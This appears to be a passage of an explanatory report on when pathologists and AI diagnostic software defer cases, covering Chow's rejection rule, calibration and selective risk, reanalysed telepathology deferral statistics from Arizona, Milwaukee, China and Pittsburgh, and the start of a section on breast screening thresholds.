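# Learning to defer in diagnostic review: when a reader or an AI system should pass a case on

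## What it means to defer a diagnosis

To defer a diagnosis is to pass a case to another reader, a further test or a later examination instead of diagnosing it now. A reader is the person who examines an image or a slide and gives a diagnosis. Remote services log the choice to defer, which makes it easy to study. From July 2005 to October 2009, pathologists in Tucson, Arizona, operated a robotic microscope at a hospital in Lake Havasu City, some 300 miles away, to give second opinions on cases that the hospital's only pathologist had already reported. The reader in Tucson could sign a case out, which meant issuing the second opinion alone, or defer it to a subspecialist or for special studies. *Fifth generation telepathology systems* (Braunhut, Graham and colleagues, 2013) reports that, of 1,815 cases, readers signed out 1,650 directly and deferred 165 (about 9%).

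An AI reviewer, meaning software that gives or checks a diagnosis, can have the same two options. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built one called Decision2Care. It works through the record of an emergency admission, requests test results, and ends with a diagnosis and a probability that it is right. The diagnosis stands if that probability is at least 0.70; otherwise, the case goes to a clinician. Using past records of 546 admissions, the software kept 269 cases and flagged the other 277.

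A count of deferrals shows how often a reader or an AI system passed a case on, but not whether those cases would otherwise have been misdiagnosed, which is harder to determine.

### Reasons for deferring

Doubt about the diagnosis is only one reason to defer. *Implementation and Validation of Telepathology Triage at Cancer Referral Center* (Mpunga, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues, 2016) reports the reasons for deferral in a pilot at Butaro District Hospital in rural Rwanda, where technicians uploaded still photographs of slides for pathologists in Boston. The programme required bone marrow aspirates and suspected blood cancers to be read on glass slides, because those diagnoses need special stains and immunohistochemistry (antibody stains that show which proteins a tissue contains). In other cases, a pathologist could decline to diagnose because the photographs were too few, out of focus or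 at too low a magnification, because the case needed another stain, or because the images did not fit the clinical history, as when a clinician reported a mass but the tissue looked normal.

The mix of reasons for deferral changed over the nine months. In the first segment, the most common reason was "need entire slide", with 91 cases (48%). In the last segment, it was the need for an expert, with 56 cases (54%), while image problems accounted for 22 (21%). Some of that shift may reflect how the reasons were categorized, since "need entire slide" was a separate category in the first segment.

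In larger networks, different people handle different reasons for deferring a case. *Telepathology and Mobile Health System for Province-Wide Pathology Consultation in Henan, China* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handled 72,916 consultations over eight years. A triage pathologist returns inadequate scans before any expert sees them and assigns the rest by subspecialty. The expert can then ask the original hospital for more stains or escalate a complex case to a higher-level hospital.

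A deferral can have several causes, and it matters which one applies. A blurred scan or a missing stain would prevent any reader from making a diagnosis, though a rescan may fix the blur and the laboratory can supply the stain. Lack of expertise depends on the reader as well as the case, so a colleague might sign out the same slide without trouble. A local rule that requires deferral for a type of specimen applies before anyone has looked, so deferrals under it don't show how sure the reader would have been. The remaining cause is doubt that persists with a good image, the right tests and the right training. Most tallies mix these causes together. The 165 Arizona deferrals, for instance, include both subspecialist consultations and special studies.

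### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) lists the three parts of an AI reviewer that may decline a case: a base classifier, an uncertainty or confidence score, and a deferral rule. Two numbers describe its performance. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, or one minus the deferral rate, and selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) formally states the usual aim, which is the lowest risk at sufficient coverage or the most coverage at a target risk. Neither number means much alone, because a system that answers only the easiest 1% of cases may make no errors.

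Decision2Care kept 269 of 546 cases, a coverage of 49.3%. It made 4 errors in the cases it kept, a selective risk of 1.5%, compared with 71 errors (13%) across all 546.

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report an error of 2.0% for a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Its average confidence was 82.6% and its accuracy was 81.5%. Accepting only answers with at least 80% confidence kept 67.9% of them, and 95.0% of those were right. Raising the threshold to 90% kept 56.0%, of which 97.4% were right. Calibration error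 was 1.8% on language tasks but 7.5% on knowledge questions, so a hospital would want to know the error for its own kind of case.

Good calibration does not guarantee a useful deferral signal. Software that assigns 92% confidence to every case and is right 92% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help in choosing which cases to defer. Software can also overstate its confidence on every case and still rank cases correctly from safest to riskiest. A correct ranking is enough for deferring the most uncertain fifth of cases, but deferring every case whose risk exceeds a set limit requires accurate probabilities.

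### Chow's rule

The standard way to set that limit comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow worked out the trade-off between error rate and rejection rate. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the study of confidence-based abstention to these two papers.

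The derivation is short. Let a wrong diagnosis cost 1, a correct one 0, and a deferral *c*. If the most probable diagnosis has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Deferring costs *c*. Deferral is therefore cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, that is, when

*p* < 1 − *c*.

If a deferral is one fifth as bad as an error, the deferral threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through this example for two classes. The classifier answers "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and defers in between. With two classes, the higher probability is always at least one half, so deferring is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as an error.

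Missed diagnoses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to defer when the expected loss from answering reaches *c*, the loss from deferring. Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for a deferral. If the probability of cancer is *q*, the expected loss is 10*q* for calling the lesion benign and 1 − *q* for calling it malignant. Both exceed 0.3 when *q* is between 3% and 70%, so a reader who is 95% sure that a lesion is benign should still pass it on.

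The single number *c* has to cover delay and the next reader's time and mistakes, so whether deferring is right also depends on who receives the case.

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares a probability with the penalty for deferring, *c*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the rule solves the problem when the true class probabilities are known. Suppose software reports 0.9 on a group of cases where it is right only 70% of the time. With *c* at 0.2, it keeps them all and incurs an average penalty of 0.3 per case, when deferring would have incurred 0.2. Underconfident software defers cases it could have handled. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold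 for each class.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, not on its exact value. With *c* at 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. A developer can therefore train software to get that one comparison right without estimating the exact probability. This works for a fixed *c*. If a service loses half its second readers, *c* rises and the service needs a comparison at a different threshold.

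Raising the threshold does not reliably improve accuracy on the kept cases when the confidence score is poor. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that this accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. In tests on film ratings where tastes had drifted over time, a confidence score based on counts of past observations violated this condition as often as random abstention did.

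Bao and colleagues ran a related medical test. They replaced the decisive test results in each record with normal findings and left the threshold unchanged. Decision2Care appropriately deferred far more cases, keeping only 4.2%. But only 84.3% of the kept diagnoses were correct, so the error rate measured on unaltered records did not hold for misleading ones.

### One deferral rate, two signals

Suppose an AI reviewer would misdiagnose 76 of 1,000 cases, and the service has the capacity to defer 200. In one version, the service defers the 200 cases with the highest uncertainty scores, which include 60 of the 76 that the AI would misdiagnose. In another, it defers 200 cases at random.

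| Policy | Errors among deferred cases | Errors among kept cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | none deferred | 76 of 1,000 | 7.6% |
| Defer 200 by uncertainty | 60 of 200 (30%) | 16 of 800 | 2.0% |
| Defer 200 at random | about 15 of 200 (7.6%) | about 61 of 800 | 7.6% |

Deferring by uncertainty and deferring at random both pass on 20% of cases, so the deferral rate alone doesn't measure the quality of the signal. Under Chow's costs, deferring by uncertainty is worthwhile if a deferral is less than 0.3 times as bad as an error, because 200 deferrals prevent 60 errors. Random deferral prevents about 15 errors, so it is worthwhile only if a deferral is less than 0.076 times as bad as an error.

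The starting error rate is realistic. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* (Mahin and Li, 2026) reports 92.4% accuracy, or 7.6% errors, for software that recommends whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The reference standard, meaning the best available truth about each case, was a tissue examination for the malignant lesions but generally expert consensus for the benign ones. The gain from deferring the most uncertain cases can be much smaller than in the example. For software that detects diabetic eye disease, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig and colleagues, 2017) reports an accuracy of at least 90% after deferring the most uncertain 20% of cases, against about 87% after deferring a random 20%.

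The 277 cases flagged by Decision2Care contained 67 of the 71 errors, whereas a random 277 would have contained about 36. Its low selective risk is partly due to case mix, meaning the types and difficulty of the cases it received. Of the 269 kept cases, 130 were appendicitis, all diagnosed correctly. The other 139 contained all 4 remaining errors, a rate of 2.9%. A hospital that sees less appendicitis should expect either lower coverage or a higher selective risk.

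Deferrals form a *calibrated abstention signal* when the error rates for deferred and kept cases are both known, and the rate would have been higher for the deferred cases. In the worked example, the rates are 30% for deferred cases and 2% for kept cases. Random deferral does not qualify because its two rates are equal.

Yes-or-no deferrals can be checked only across fairly large groups of cases, not one at a time. The software would have diagnosed 140 of the 200 uncertain cases above correctly, but that alone doesn't make deferring them a mistake. Even with 269 kept cases, the 95% confidence interval for Decision2Care's accuracy on them runs from 96.2% to 99.4%, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.8%.

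The error rate among deferred cases, the higher of the two, is hard to measure because nobody issued those diagnoses. Software can compute an answer even for the cases it defers, but a reader who passes a slide on often leaves no answer to score. The Henan network is an exception, because referring hospitals could record a preliminary diagnosis when they sent a case. Shi and colleagues found that the hospital and the expert disagreed on whether the lesion was malignant in 177 of 1,027 such cases (17.2%), which is an estimate of that rate with the expert's opinion as the reference standard. But hospitals uploaded only selected cases, so the platform has no matching figure for the ones they kept, and 17.2% could reflect either well-chosen referrals or the hospitals' usual error rate.

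### Imposed deferral and learned abstention

With a threshold, the model produces probabilities and whoever runs it decides which ones are high enough to accept. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish this from explicit abstention, in which "I don't know" is one of the model's possible answers and the model learns in training when to choose it. For GLiDE, they derived the training targets for that answer from the model's own confidence before the final stage of training, so that it would learn to abstain where its knowledge was weak. Abstention in this sense means withholding an answer, whether or not anyone is there to take over the case. Mao treats it as a special case of deferral, with a single expert and a constant cost.

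A hospital can raise a confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in an afternoon without retraining the model, though any miscalibration in the model's probabilities will affect which cases are deferred. A learned "I don't know" reflects the balance of costs that its developers built into the training, and changing that balance generally means retraining. However, Mao recounts that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that thresholding a model's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible classifier. They proposed training a separate function to decide when to abstain. A service can also use both mechanisms, accepting "I don't know" when the model selects it and deferring any remaining answer whose confidence falls below a threshold.

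A pathologist's deferral is closer to the learned kind. It comes from training and habit, the pathologist usually gives no probability with it, and the service has no threshold to adjust.

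## Telepathology in Arizona and Michigan: why readers deferred at different rates

Ten pathologists took turns reading cases for the second-opinion service between Lake Havasu City and Tucson, so differences in their habits would show up in their deferral rates. Braunhut and colleagues published a count for each pathologist, and the individual rates ranged from 4.8% to 21.3%.

The Arizona counts give little support to the obvious explanation, that readers deferred at different rates because they had different specialties. If specialty mattered, a pathologist who mostly reads skin biopsies might defer more kidney cases than a kidney specialist. However, the article's own statistical tests have faults that need correcting before they can be relied on.

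### How the Lake Havasu–Tucson service worked

Havasu Regional Medical Center handled 3,000 to 4,000 surgical pathology cases a year. Its pathologist picked out all the new cancers and any other challenging cases for review in Tucson. The service ended when the hospital moved its laboratory work to a commercial company to save money. By then the hospital had sent 1,862 cases, and the published analysis covers 1,815 of them.

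The pathologist on duty in Tucson, called the triage pathologist, had the first report and the patient's history, and the two pathologists could talk by video during the review. The triage pathologist had to write the final report even after consulting a subspecialist, so deferring a case did not remove it from their workload.

This choice differs somewhat from the one Chow's rule describes, because the reader already had a colleague's diagnosis. A reader who trusted that colleague might sign out a case that would have looked doubtful on its own. A short conversation could also settle a doubt before it led to a deferral. Routine cases stayed in Lake Havasu City, so the overall deferral rate of 9.1% applies to cancers and difficult specimens rather than a pathologist's whole workload.

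The ten pathologists represented nine subspecialties, including skin, breast, and gastrointestinal and liver disease. On triage duty, they read cases both inside and outside their own fields, so each reader's deferral rates for the two groups of cases can be compared.

The table below gives the published counts. Subtracting the outside-specialty columns from the totals gives the within-specialty counts. The last column applies each reader's outside-specialty rate to that reader's specialty cases. That column and the recalculated tests that follow are not in the original article.

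| Reader | Deferred, all cases | Deferred outside specialty | Deferred within specialty | Within-specialty deferrals predicted by the outside rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 501 (4.8%) | 17 of 344 (4.9%) | 7 of 157 (4.5%) | 7.8 |
| B | 30 of 369 (8.1%) | 25 of 321 (7.8%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) | 3.7 |
| C | 24 of 188 (12.8%) | 22 of 150 (14.7%) | 2 of 38 (5.3%) | 5.6 |
| D | 37 of 174 (21.3%) | 36 of 165 (21.8%) | 1 of 9 (11.1%) | 2.0 |
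| E | 12 of 166 (7.2%) | 12 of 161 (7.5%) | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |
| F | 12 of 139 (8.6%) | 10 of 109 (9.2%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 2.8 |
| G | 9 of 85 (10.6%) | 9 of 83 (10.8%) | 0 of 2 | 0.2 |
| H | 6 of 84 (7.1%) | 6 of 76 (7.9%) | 0 of 8 | 0.6 |
| I | 7 of 58 (12.1%) | 5 of 50 (10.0%) | 2 of 8 (25.0%) | 0.8 |
| J | 4 of 51 (7.8%) | 4 of 50 (8.0%) | 0 of 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 165 of 1,815 (9.1%) | 146 of 1,509 (9.7%) | 19 of 306 (6.2%) | about 24 |

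The article prints Reader C's overall deferral rate as 14.79%, but this report uses 12.8%, which is the rate the counts give (24 of 188). The article's average of the ten individual rates, 10.05%, can also be reproduced only with 12.8%, so 14.79% is almost certainly an error. It seems to have affected the statistical tests.

### Specialty made little measurable difference

Readers deferred 6.2% of the cases in their own specialty and 9.7% of the others, but the mix of readers differed between the two groups, which may explain some of the gap. Reader A, who had the lowest overall deferral rate, read 157 of the 306 specialty cases and only 344 of the 1,509 others. The article doesn't give Reader A's specialty. A gastrointestinal or genitourinary pathologist could easily have had that many specialty cases, since those two areas supplied 29% and 26% of the specimens for which the article compares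 diagnoses.

Readers deferred 19 of the 306 specialty cases. They would have deferred about 30 at the pooled outside-specialty rate of 9.7%, and about 24 if each reader had deferred at their own outside-specialty rate. So about half of the apparent effect comes from which readers handled the cases, and chance could easily account for the remaining gap of five deferrals. A Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares specialty cases with other cases separately for each reader and then combines the results, gives a p-value of about 0.33, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in three if specialty had no effect.

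Specialty could still affect how often readers defer. There were so few specialty deferrals that the 95% confidence interval is wide. A reader's odds of deferring a specialty case could be anywhere from about half to about 1.3 times the odds for another case, a range that includes a useful reduction. But specialty is not the main reason for the spread between readers, because the spread is just as large when every specialty case is left out. Outside their own fields, Reader A deferred 4.9% of cases and Reader D deferred 21.8%.

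Braunhut and colleagues noticed that eight of the ten readers deferred a smaller percentage of cases within their specialty, and suggested that this might be a trend. Four of the eight (E, G, H and J) deferred no specialty cases, but they read only 16 between them and would have deferred only about one at their usual rates.

The article also reports a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between two rates for each reader could be zero. The published result, supposedly comparing specialty cases with other cases, is t = 0.032 with a p-value of 0.9754. Running that comparison on the rates in the table gives a t of about 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.15. Comparing each reader's overall rate with their outside-specialty rate, using the incorrect 14.79% for Reader C, reproduces the published numbers to the last digit. Those two rates share 1,509 of the 1,815 cases, so they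 would be close even if specialty mattered a good deal. The p-value of 0.9754 is therefore not evidence for or against an effect of specialty.

### Two readers account for most of the spread

A chi-square test can show whether ten readers with the same underlying deferral rate would differ this much by chance. Overall, readers deferred exactly one case in eleven, so *p* = 1/11. A reader with *n* cases and *d* deferrals adds

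(*d* − *np*)² / (*np*(1 − *p*))

to the total. Reader D should have deferred about 15.8 of 174 cases but deferred 37, which adds 31.2. Reader A should have deferred about 45.5 of 501 but deferred 24, which adds 11.2. The total for all ten readers is about 48, on 9 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would push it above 16.9 only one time in twenty, and above 48 less than one time in a million.

Braunhut and colleagues report a much smaller value, 20.52, and a second value of 20.23 for cases outside each reader's specialty. Treating the ten outside-specialty percentages as case counts in the test gives almost exactly 20.23. Treating the overall rates the same way gives about 20.2, close to the published 20.52. If they ran the tests this way, Reader A's 501 cases carried no more weight than Reader J's 51. The actual counts give an outside-specialty value of about 44. The article was right that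 readers differed, and the evidence was stronger than it reported.

The counts support a simpler description than the paper's division of readers into low, intermediate and high users of deferral. The eight readers other than A and D deferred 104 of 1,140 cases, again about 9%, and the differences among them are no larger than chance would ordinarily produce (chi-square 5.5 on 7 degrees of freedom). Leaving out the two most extreme readers is bound to make the rest look more alike, so some real differences may remain among the eight. But the individual rates for the smaller caseloads are very uncertain. Reader J deferred 4 of 51 cases, and the 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19% is too wide to show whether Reader J was cautious or bold.

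The difference between Readers A and D is large enough to affect how a service runs. If every case had been deferred at Reader A's rate, the service would have had about 87 deferrals over the four years, compared with about 386 at Reader D's rate.

Case mix could explain part of this. For it to explain all of Reader D's rate, that reader's cases would have needed to be more than twice as likely as average to prompt a deferral. That seems a large difference for 174 cases from a single hospital if the duty rota ignored case type, but the article doesn't describe the rota. Readers may also have served in different years, and image quality or the hospital's choice of cases may have changed over that time. The team recorded the date, reader and organ system for each case, so it could have compared readers on similar specimens. The published tables give deferrals by reader and diagnoses by organ,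 but not deferrals by reader and organ together.

### The suggestion about personality

Braunhut and colleagues found no effect of specialty, so they suggest that other human factors, possibly including personality type, affect whether a reader agrees with an outside diagnosis. They propose giving pathologists the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into sixteen types, and comparing each pathologist's type with how often they defer and how often they call a lesion equivocal.

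The ten readers did not take a personality test, so the evidence for the suggestion is indirect. The main evidence is a reported strong relationship between a reader's deferral rates inside and outside the reader's specialty. If some people are more inclined to defer, both rates should be high or low together. But the correlation between the two rates in the table is only about 0.26, which could easily arise by chance with ten readers. It is weak partly because half of the readers had eight or fewer specialty cases. The overall and outside-specialty rates are strongly related, but they are based mostly on the same cases.

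Even a solid correlation would leave several possible explanations besides personality. Reader D may have trained in a department that ordered special stains freely, or may have had a liver pathologist in the next office. Reader A may have known the Lake Havasu pathologist well and settled doubts over the video link. The readers may also have differed in experience. Any of these could explain a stable habit of deferring, and a personality questionnaire could not separate them without information on training, experience and working conditions.

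### The accuracy of deferred diagnoses

Readers who deferred left no provisional diagnosis, so the Arizona data don't show whether the deferred cases were harder than the others or whether the readers would have got them wrong. The article also doesn't report how many of the 165 deferrals went to a subspecialist and how many were for special studies.

Braunhut and colleagues compared the Tucson diagnoses with the original ones. The two agreed in 1,595 of 1,692 reviews (94.3%). Of the rest, 49 had major discrepancies, which would change the patient's treatment, and 48 had minor ones. The total of 1,692 equals the 1,650 cases that readers signed out directly plus 42 that two pathologists viewed at first, so the comparison apparently leaves out the deferred cases. It also doesn't show which diagnosis was wrong when the two differed.

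The article also gives no discrepancy rate for each reader, which would help to interpret Reader A's low deferral rate. If Reader A was correctly diagnosing cases that colleagues would have deferred, the service should have wanted more readers like that, but frequent errors in those cases would mean Reader A was deferring too little.

Comparing deferral rates by organ would have partly tested whether readers deferred when a diagnosis was likely to be wrong. Genitourinary specimens accounted for 34 of the 49 major discrepancies, at a rate of 7.7%, while breast and head and neck specimens had none. Readers who deferred for this reason should have deferred genitourinary cases more often than breast cases.

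### Iron Mountain and Milwaukee

An older Department of Veterans Affairs service had a stricter routine. The veterans' hospital in Iron Mountain, Michigan, had no pathologist on site, so pathologists 220 miles away in Milwaukee operated its microscope and made the first diagnosis. *Routine surgical telepathology in the Department of Veterans Affairs* (Dunn, Choi and colleagues, 1999) describes the service's first 2,200 cases. For each one, the reader could give a diagnosis or defer until the glass slides arrived in Milwaukee.

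After a remote diagnosis, the same pathologist read the slides again under an ordinary microscope. If the two diagnoses disagreed, the pathologist issued a revised report and someone telephoned the patient's doctor immediately. A third pathologist reviewed every revision. The group then agreed on a final diagnosis or, if it could not agree, sent the slides to the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology.

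The same pathologist read each case remotely and on glass, so differences between pathologists did not affect the comparison. Dunn and colleagues divided the 2,000 cases after the first 200 into ten consecutive sets of 200. In every set, the remote and glass-slide diagnoses agreed on clinically significant points in 99% to 100% of cases. The average viewing time fell from 10.26 minutes per case in the first set to 3.58 minutes in the last.

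This is a measure of selective risk, since it covers only the cases that readers chose to answer remotely. It tends to understate errors, because a pathologist who misinterprets a lesion on a screen may misinterpret it again on glass, and the two readings will then agree. It also doesn't show how accurate remote diagnosis would have been for the deferred cases, since they had no remote diagnosis to compare with the final one.

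Braunhut and colleagues report that the deferral rates of seven readers ranged from 2.5% to 32.7% over twelve years and more than 11,000 cases. The highest rate was thirteen times the lowest, compared with a little more than four times in Arizona. Chance would not produce a difference this large unless the readers at the two ends handled very few cases.

A later account of the Milwaukee service gives ten readers and deferral rates of 4% to 21%, which matches the Arizona study's ten readers and rates of 4.79% to 21.26%. Someone most likely mixed up the two studies, so 2.5% to 32.7% is the safer range to quote for Milwaukee. Krupinski and Weinstein, who helped report the Milwaukee results, had also worked on the 1999 paper. The later account adds that some of the highest rates came from relatively young pathologists. If that isn't another mistake, experience deserves at least as much attention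 as personality.

In Tucson, a reader could defer to someone who knew more about the organ. In Milwaukee, the same reader reviewed the deferred case again with a better view of the slide. Differences in access to specialist colleagues therefore can't be the main cause of the spread in Milwaukee's deferral rates. Readers there must have differed in the cases they received, in how well they could work from a screen, or in how much doubt they would accept before waiting for the glass slide. Waiting was a small burden compared with seeking a specialist's second opinion, since the slides were coming to Milwaukee anyway. A reader who didn't much mind the delay would defer often, as Chow's rule prescribes when *c* is small.

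### When every reader sees the same slides

An experiment that gives every reader the same slides can separate a reader's habits from the cases that reader happened to receive, which neither service can fully do. Ronald Weinstein, one of the people behind the Arizona service, published such an experiment with two colleagues in 1987, in what Braunhut and colleagues call the first scientific paper on telepathology. Six pathologists judged frozen sections of breast tissue both through a microscope and on video. Frozen sections are slices cut from quickly frozen tissue so that a surgeon can have an answer during the operation. The pathologists could classify a section as "equivocal for malignancy".

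The six pathologists differed significantly in how often they chose "equivocal", but each chose it about as often on video as with the microscope. Differences in caseload can't explain the variation between pathologists, because all six were judging breast sections under controlled conditions.

*Human performance studies of the video microscopy component* (1992) describes a comparison of the same design, in which six pathologists read breast frozen sections from 115 patients by both video and microscope. The comparison used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the share of cancers a reader would catch against the share of benign lesions the reader would wrongly call cancer, at every possible cut-off between benign and malignant. The curve measures how well a reader can tell the two apart, and the reader's choice of cut-off determines their position on it. The curves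 for video and microscope were nearly identical, although video took significantly longer.

Two pathologists can have the same deferral rate for different reasons. One may defer often because benign and malignant lesions look alike to that pathologist. Another may tell them apart well but want to be 98% sure before signing a report. More training would help the first, while the second needs a conversation about how much certainty the service expects.

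Weinstein's finding supports a personal threshold better than anything in the Arizona tables. But it doesn't show that the threshold is a personality trait, because one learned during training would also be stable between a microscope and a screen. "Equivocal" is also a hedged answer rather than a deferral, since the pathologist who chose it did not have to write to a colleague, wait for slides or face a surgeon who wanted an answer.

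The same readers can also defer at very different rates depending on the task. In *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy*, eight pathologists scored small cores of tissue for HER2 and Ki-67, two proteins that laboratories measure in cancers. They could decline to score a core. The researchers removed the cores that most of the pathologists declined, because of poor preparation or too little tumour. The results for the remaining cores were as follows.

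| Protein | Declined with a microscope | Declined on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| HER2 | 13 of 704 scores (1.8%) | 10 of 704 scores (1.4%) |
| Ki-67 | 120 of 712 scores (16.9%) | 103 of 712 scores (14.5%) |

Readers deferred about as often on screen as at the microscope, but about nine times as often or more on Ki-67 as on HER2. A service that compared one reader's deferral rate on HER2 with another's on Ki-67 would therefore find a large difference that had nothing to do with either reader.

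### Deferrals recorded by reason

A second Arizona service, which linked two university hospitals six miles apart in Tucson, recorded its deferrals more usefully. The smaller hospital had one part-time pathologist each day, drawn from a rota, who sent scanned slides of new cancers and other difficult cases to the larger one. Staff pathologists there reviewed the slides each afternoon with residents and medical students. *Virtual slide telepathology for an academic teaching hospital surgical pathology quality assurance* (Graham, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2009) gives the results for the first 329 cases.

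The reviewers deferred 12 cases (3.6%), 6 because they wanted to see the glass slides and 6 because they wanted more tests, usually immunohistochemistry. A better scanner might have prevented some of the requests for glass, but not the requests for tests. The report lists no deferrals for lack of expertise.

The 3.6% deferral rate is well below the 9.1% for Lake Havasu City, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The university's pathologists ran both services, and both services received new cancers and difficult cases. One plausible reason for the lower rate is that several pathologists could look at the screen together. A reader working alone has to defer to get a colleague's opinion, while a reader in a group can ask someone in the room, so the same doubt isn't counted as a deferral. The first readers at the small hospital also came from an academic group, and may have studied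 cases more thoroughly before sending them than a lone community pathologist could.

### Frozen sections

Deferral rates for frozen sections are generally higher, because the pathologist has little tissue and less than an hour. A pathologist who defers waits for permanent sections, which take longer to prepare but show more detail. Meanwhile, the surgeon has to decide how to proceed without a firm answer.

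*Telepathology consultation for frozen section diagnosis in China* (Huang, Lei and colleagues, 2018) compares remote and on-site reading over two and a half years. Eleven senior pathologists served 71 hospitals through an online platform based in Guangzhou. They deferred 507 of 5,233 remote cases (9.7%). At Nanfang Hospital, a large teaching hospital in the same city, pathologists deferred 860 of the 6,205 cases (13.9%) they read on site.

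Pathologists may have deferred less often on the remote cases because the cases were different, not because they were more certain without the slide in hand. Breast tissue made up 30% of the remote cases but 16% of those at Nanfang Hospital, where another 13% came from the central nervous system. Huang and colleagues attributed 37% of the remote deferrals to the limits of frozen sections themselves. With a follicular tumour of the thyroid, for instance, the pathologist has to look for invasion across many samples, and a few frozen slices aren't enough.

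Permanent sections, the reference standard, contradicted 11 of the 4,726 diagnoses in the answered remote cases, or 0.2%. Two were false alarms and nine were missed tumours. In most of the nine, the frozen section did not include the cancer or the laboratory had been unable to slice that part of the tissue properly. A reader who was perfectly calibrated about the slide could still miss these cancers because nothing on it gave reason for doubt, so a deferral policy can't catch such errors, however low its threshold.

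Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between the senior pathologists, but they don't report each pathologist's deferral rate, so we can't tell whether some reached similarly low error rates by deferring a much larger share of their cases than others.

### New equipment in Pittsburgh

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center has used telepathology for brain surgery since 2002. In 2018, after the manufacturer stopped supporting its old robotic microscopes, the center replaced them with machines that had better optics and let a pathologist view several regions of a slide at once. According to CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2020), pathologists then deferred 26% of remote cases and 24% of glass cases read at the main hospital, which is not a significant difference. The underlying counts give slightly different rates, 27% of remote cases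 (53 of 193) and 22% of glass cases (68 of 310), but the difference is still not significant.

The centre's remote deferral rate had been 19.7% from 2002 to 2006, and it rose after the equipment improved. The rate for glass slides, which pathologists read with ordinary microscopes, also rose, from 10.6% to about 22%. Something besides the equipment must have changed, such as the mix of patients, the staff or the local custom about when to write "defer". Without the glass-slide figures, someone could mistake the rise in remote deferrals for a loss of confidence caused by the new machines. The gap between remote and glass reading narrowed from about 9 percentage points to about 5.

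Local custom probably also explains some of the difference between hospitals. *Primary frozen section diagnosis by robotic microscopy and virtual slide telepathology* describes a Toronto hospital with no pathologist on site, where neurosurgeons submitted over 95% of the frozen sections. Huang and colleagues cite a firm diagnosis in 92.3% of the Toronto cases, so just under 8% were deferred. Pittsburgh's deferral rate is about three times as high for similar work. The Pittsburgh team counted a case as deferred if the word "defer" appeared in the record of the operation, and its pathologists tended to defer when they saw suspicious cells in a tiny fragment of tissue. A pathologist elsewhere might report the same fragment as "suspicious, more tissue needed" without the case being counted as a deferral.

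Unlike the Arizona and Milwaukee records, the Pittsburgh records also include a provisional assessment for the deferred cases. Pathologists wrote down an impression during the operation even when they deferred, so the team could compare it with the final diagnosis. The two matched exactly in 14% of deferred cases, compared with 50% of the others. Pathologists named the wrong disease process in 7% of deferred cases, compared with 2% of the others.

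A useful deferral signal should produce this pattern, but some of it would appear anyway, because a pathologist who defers will often write something vague, such as "atypical cells", which can't match a final diagnosis exactly. The figures for wrong disease processes are more persuasive, because those pathologists committed to an answer that was incorrect, but 7% of 121 deferrals is only about eight cases. All 13 of the discrepancies serious enough to affect treatment were in cases that pathologists had not deferred. Either deferral kept serious errors from reaching the operating room, or pathologists who deferred had said too little to be seriously wrong. To find out which, a service would have to ask each deferring pathologist for a best guess and a probability before the case moved on.

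## Breast and tuberculosis screening: choosing when software hands a case to clinicians

Unlike most pathologists, screening software records a score for every image, including those it passes to clinicians. Screening programmes also keep their radiologists' opinions and later find out which women had cancer. A developer can therefore check thousands of past cases to see where the software was right and the clinicians were wrong, or the reverse, and work out which scores should lead to a deferral.

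Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader or an AI system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader or system clears. In breast screening, radiologists examine mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and recall women for more tests if anything looks suspicious. Most recalled women do not have cancer, and their recalls are called false positives.

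### Two thresholds on one score

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested software from Vara, a Berlin company that also funded the study. The software scores each examination from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious images. It classifies examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest.

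This looks like Chow's rule for two classes, but the team used threshold search instead of deriving the thresholds from a stated penalty for deferral. They tried pairs of thresholds on validation data (cases set aside for such choices), calculated the combined accuracy of software and radiologist for each pair, and picked a good one. For the main result, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one.

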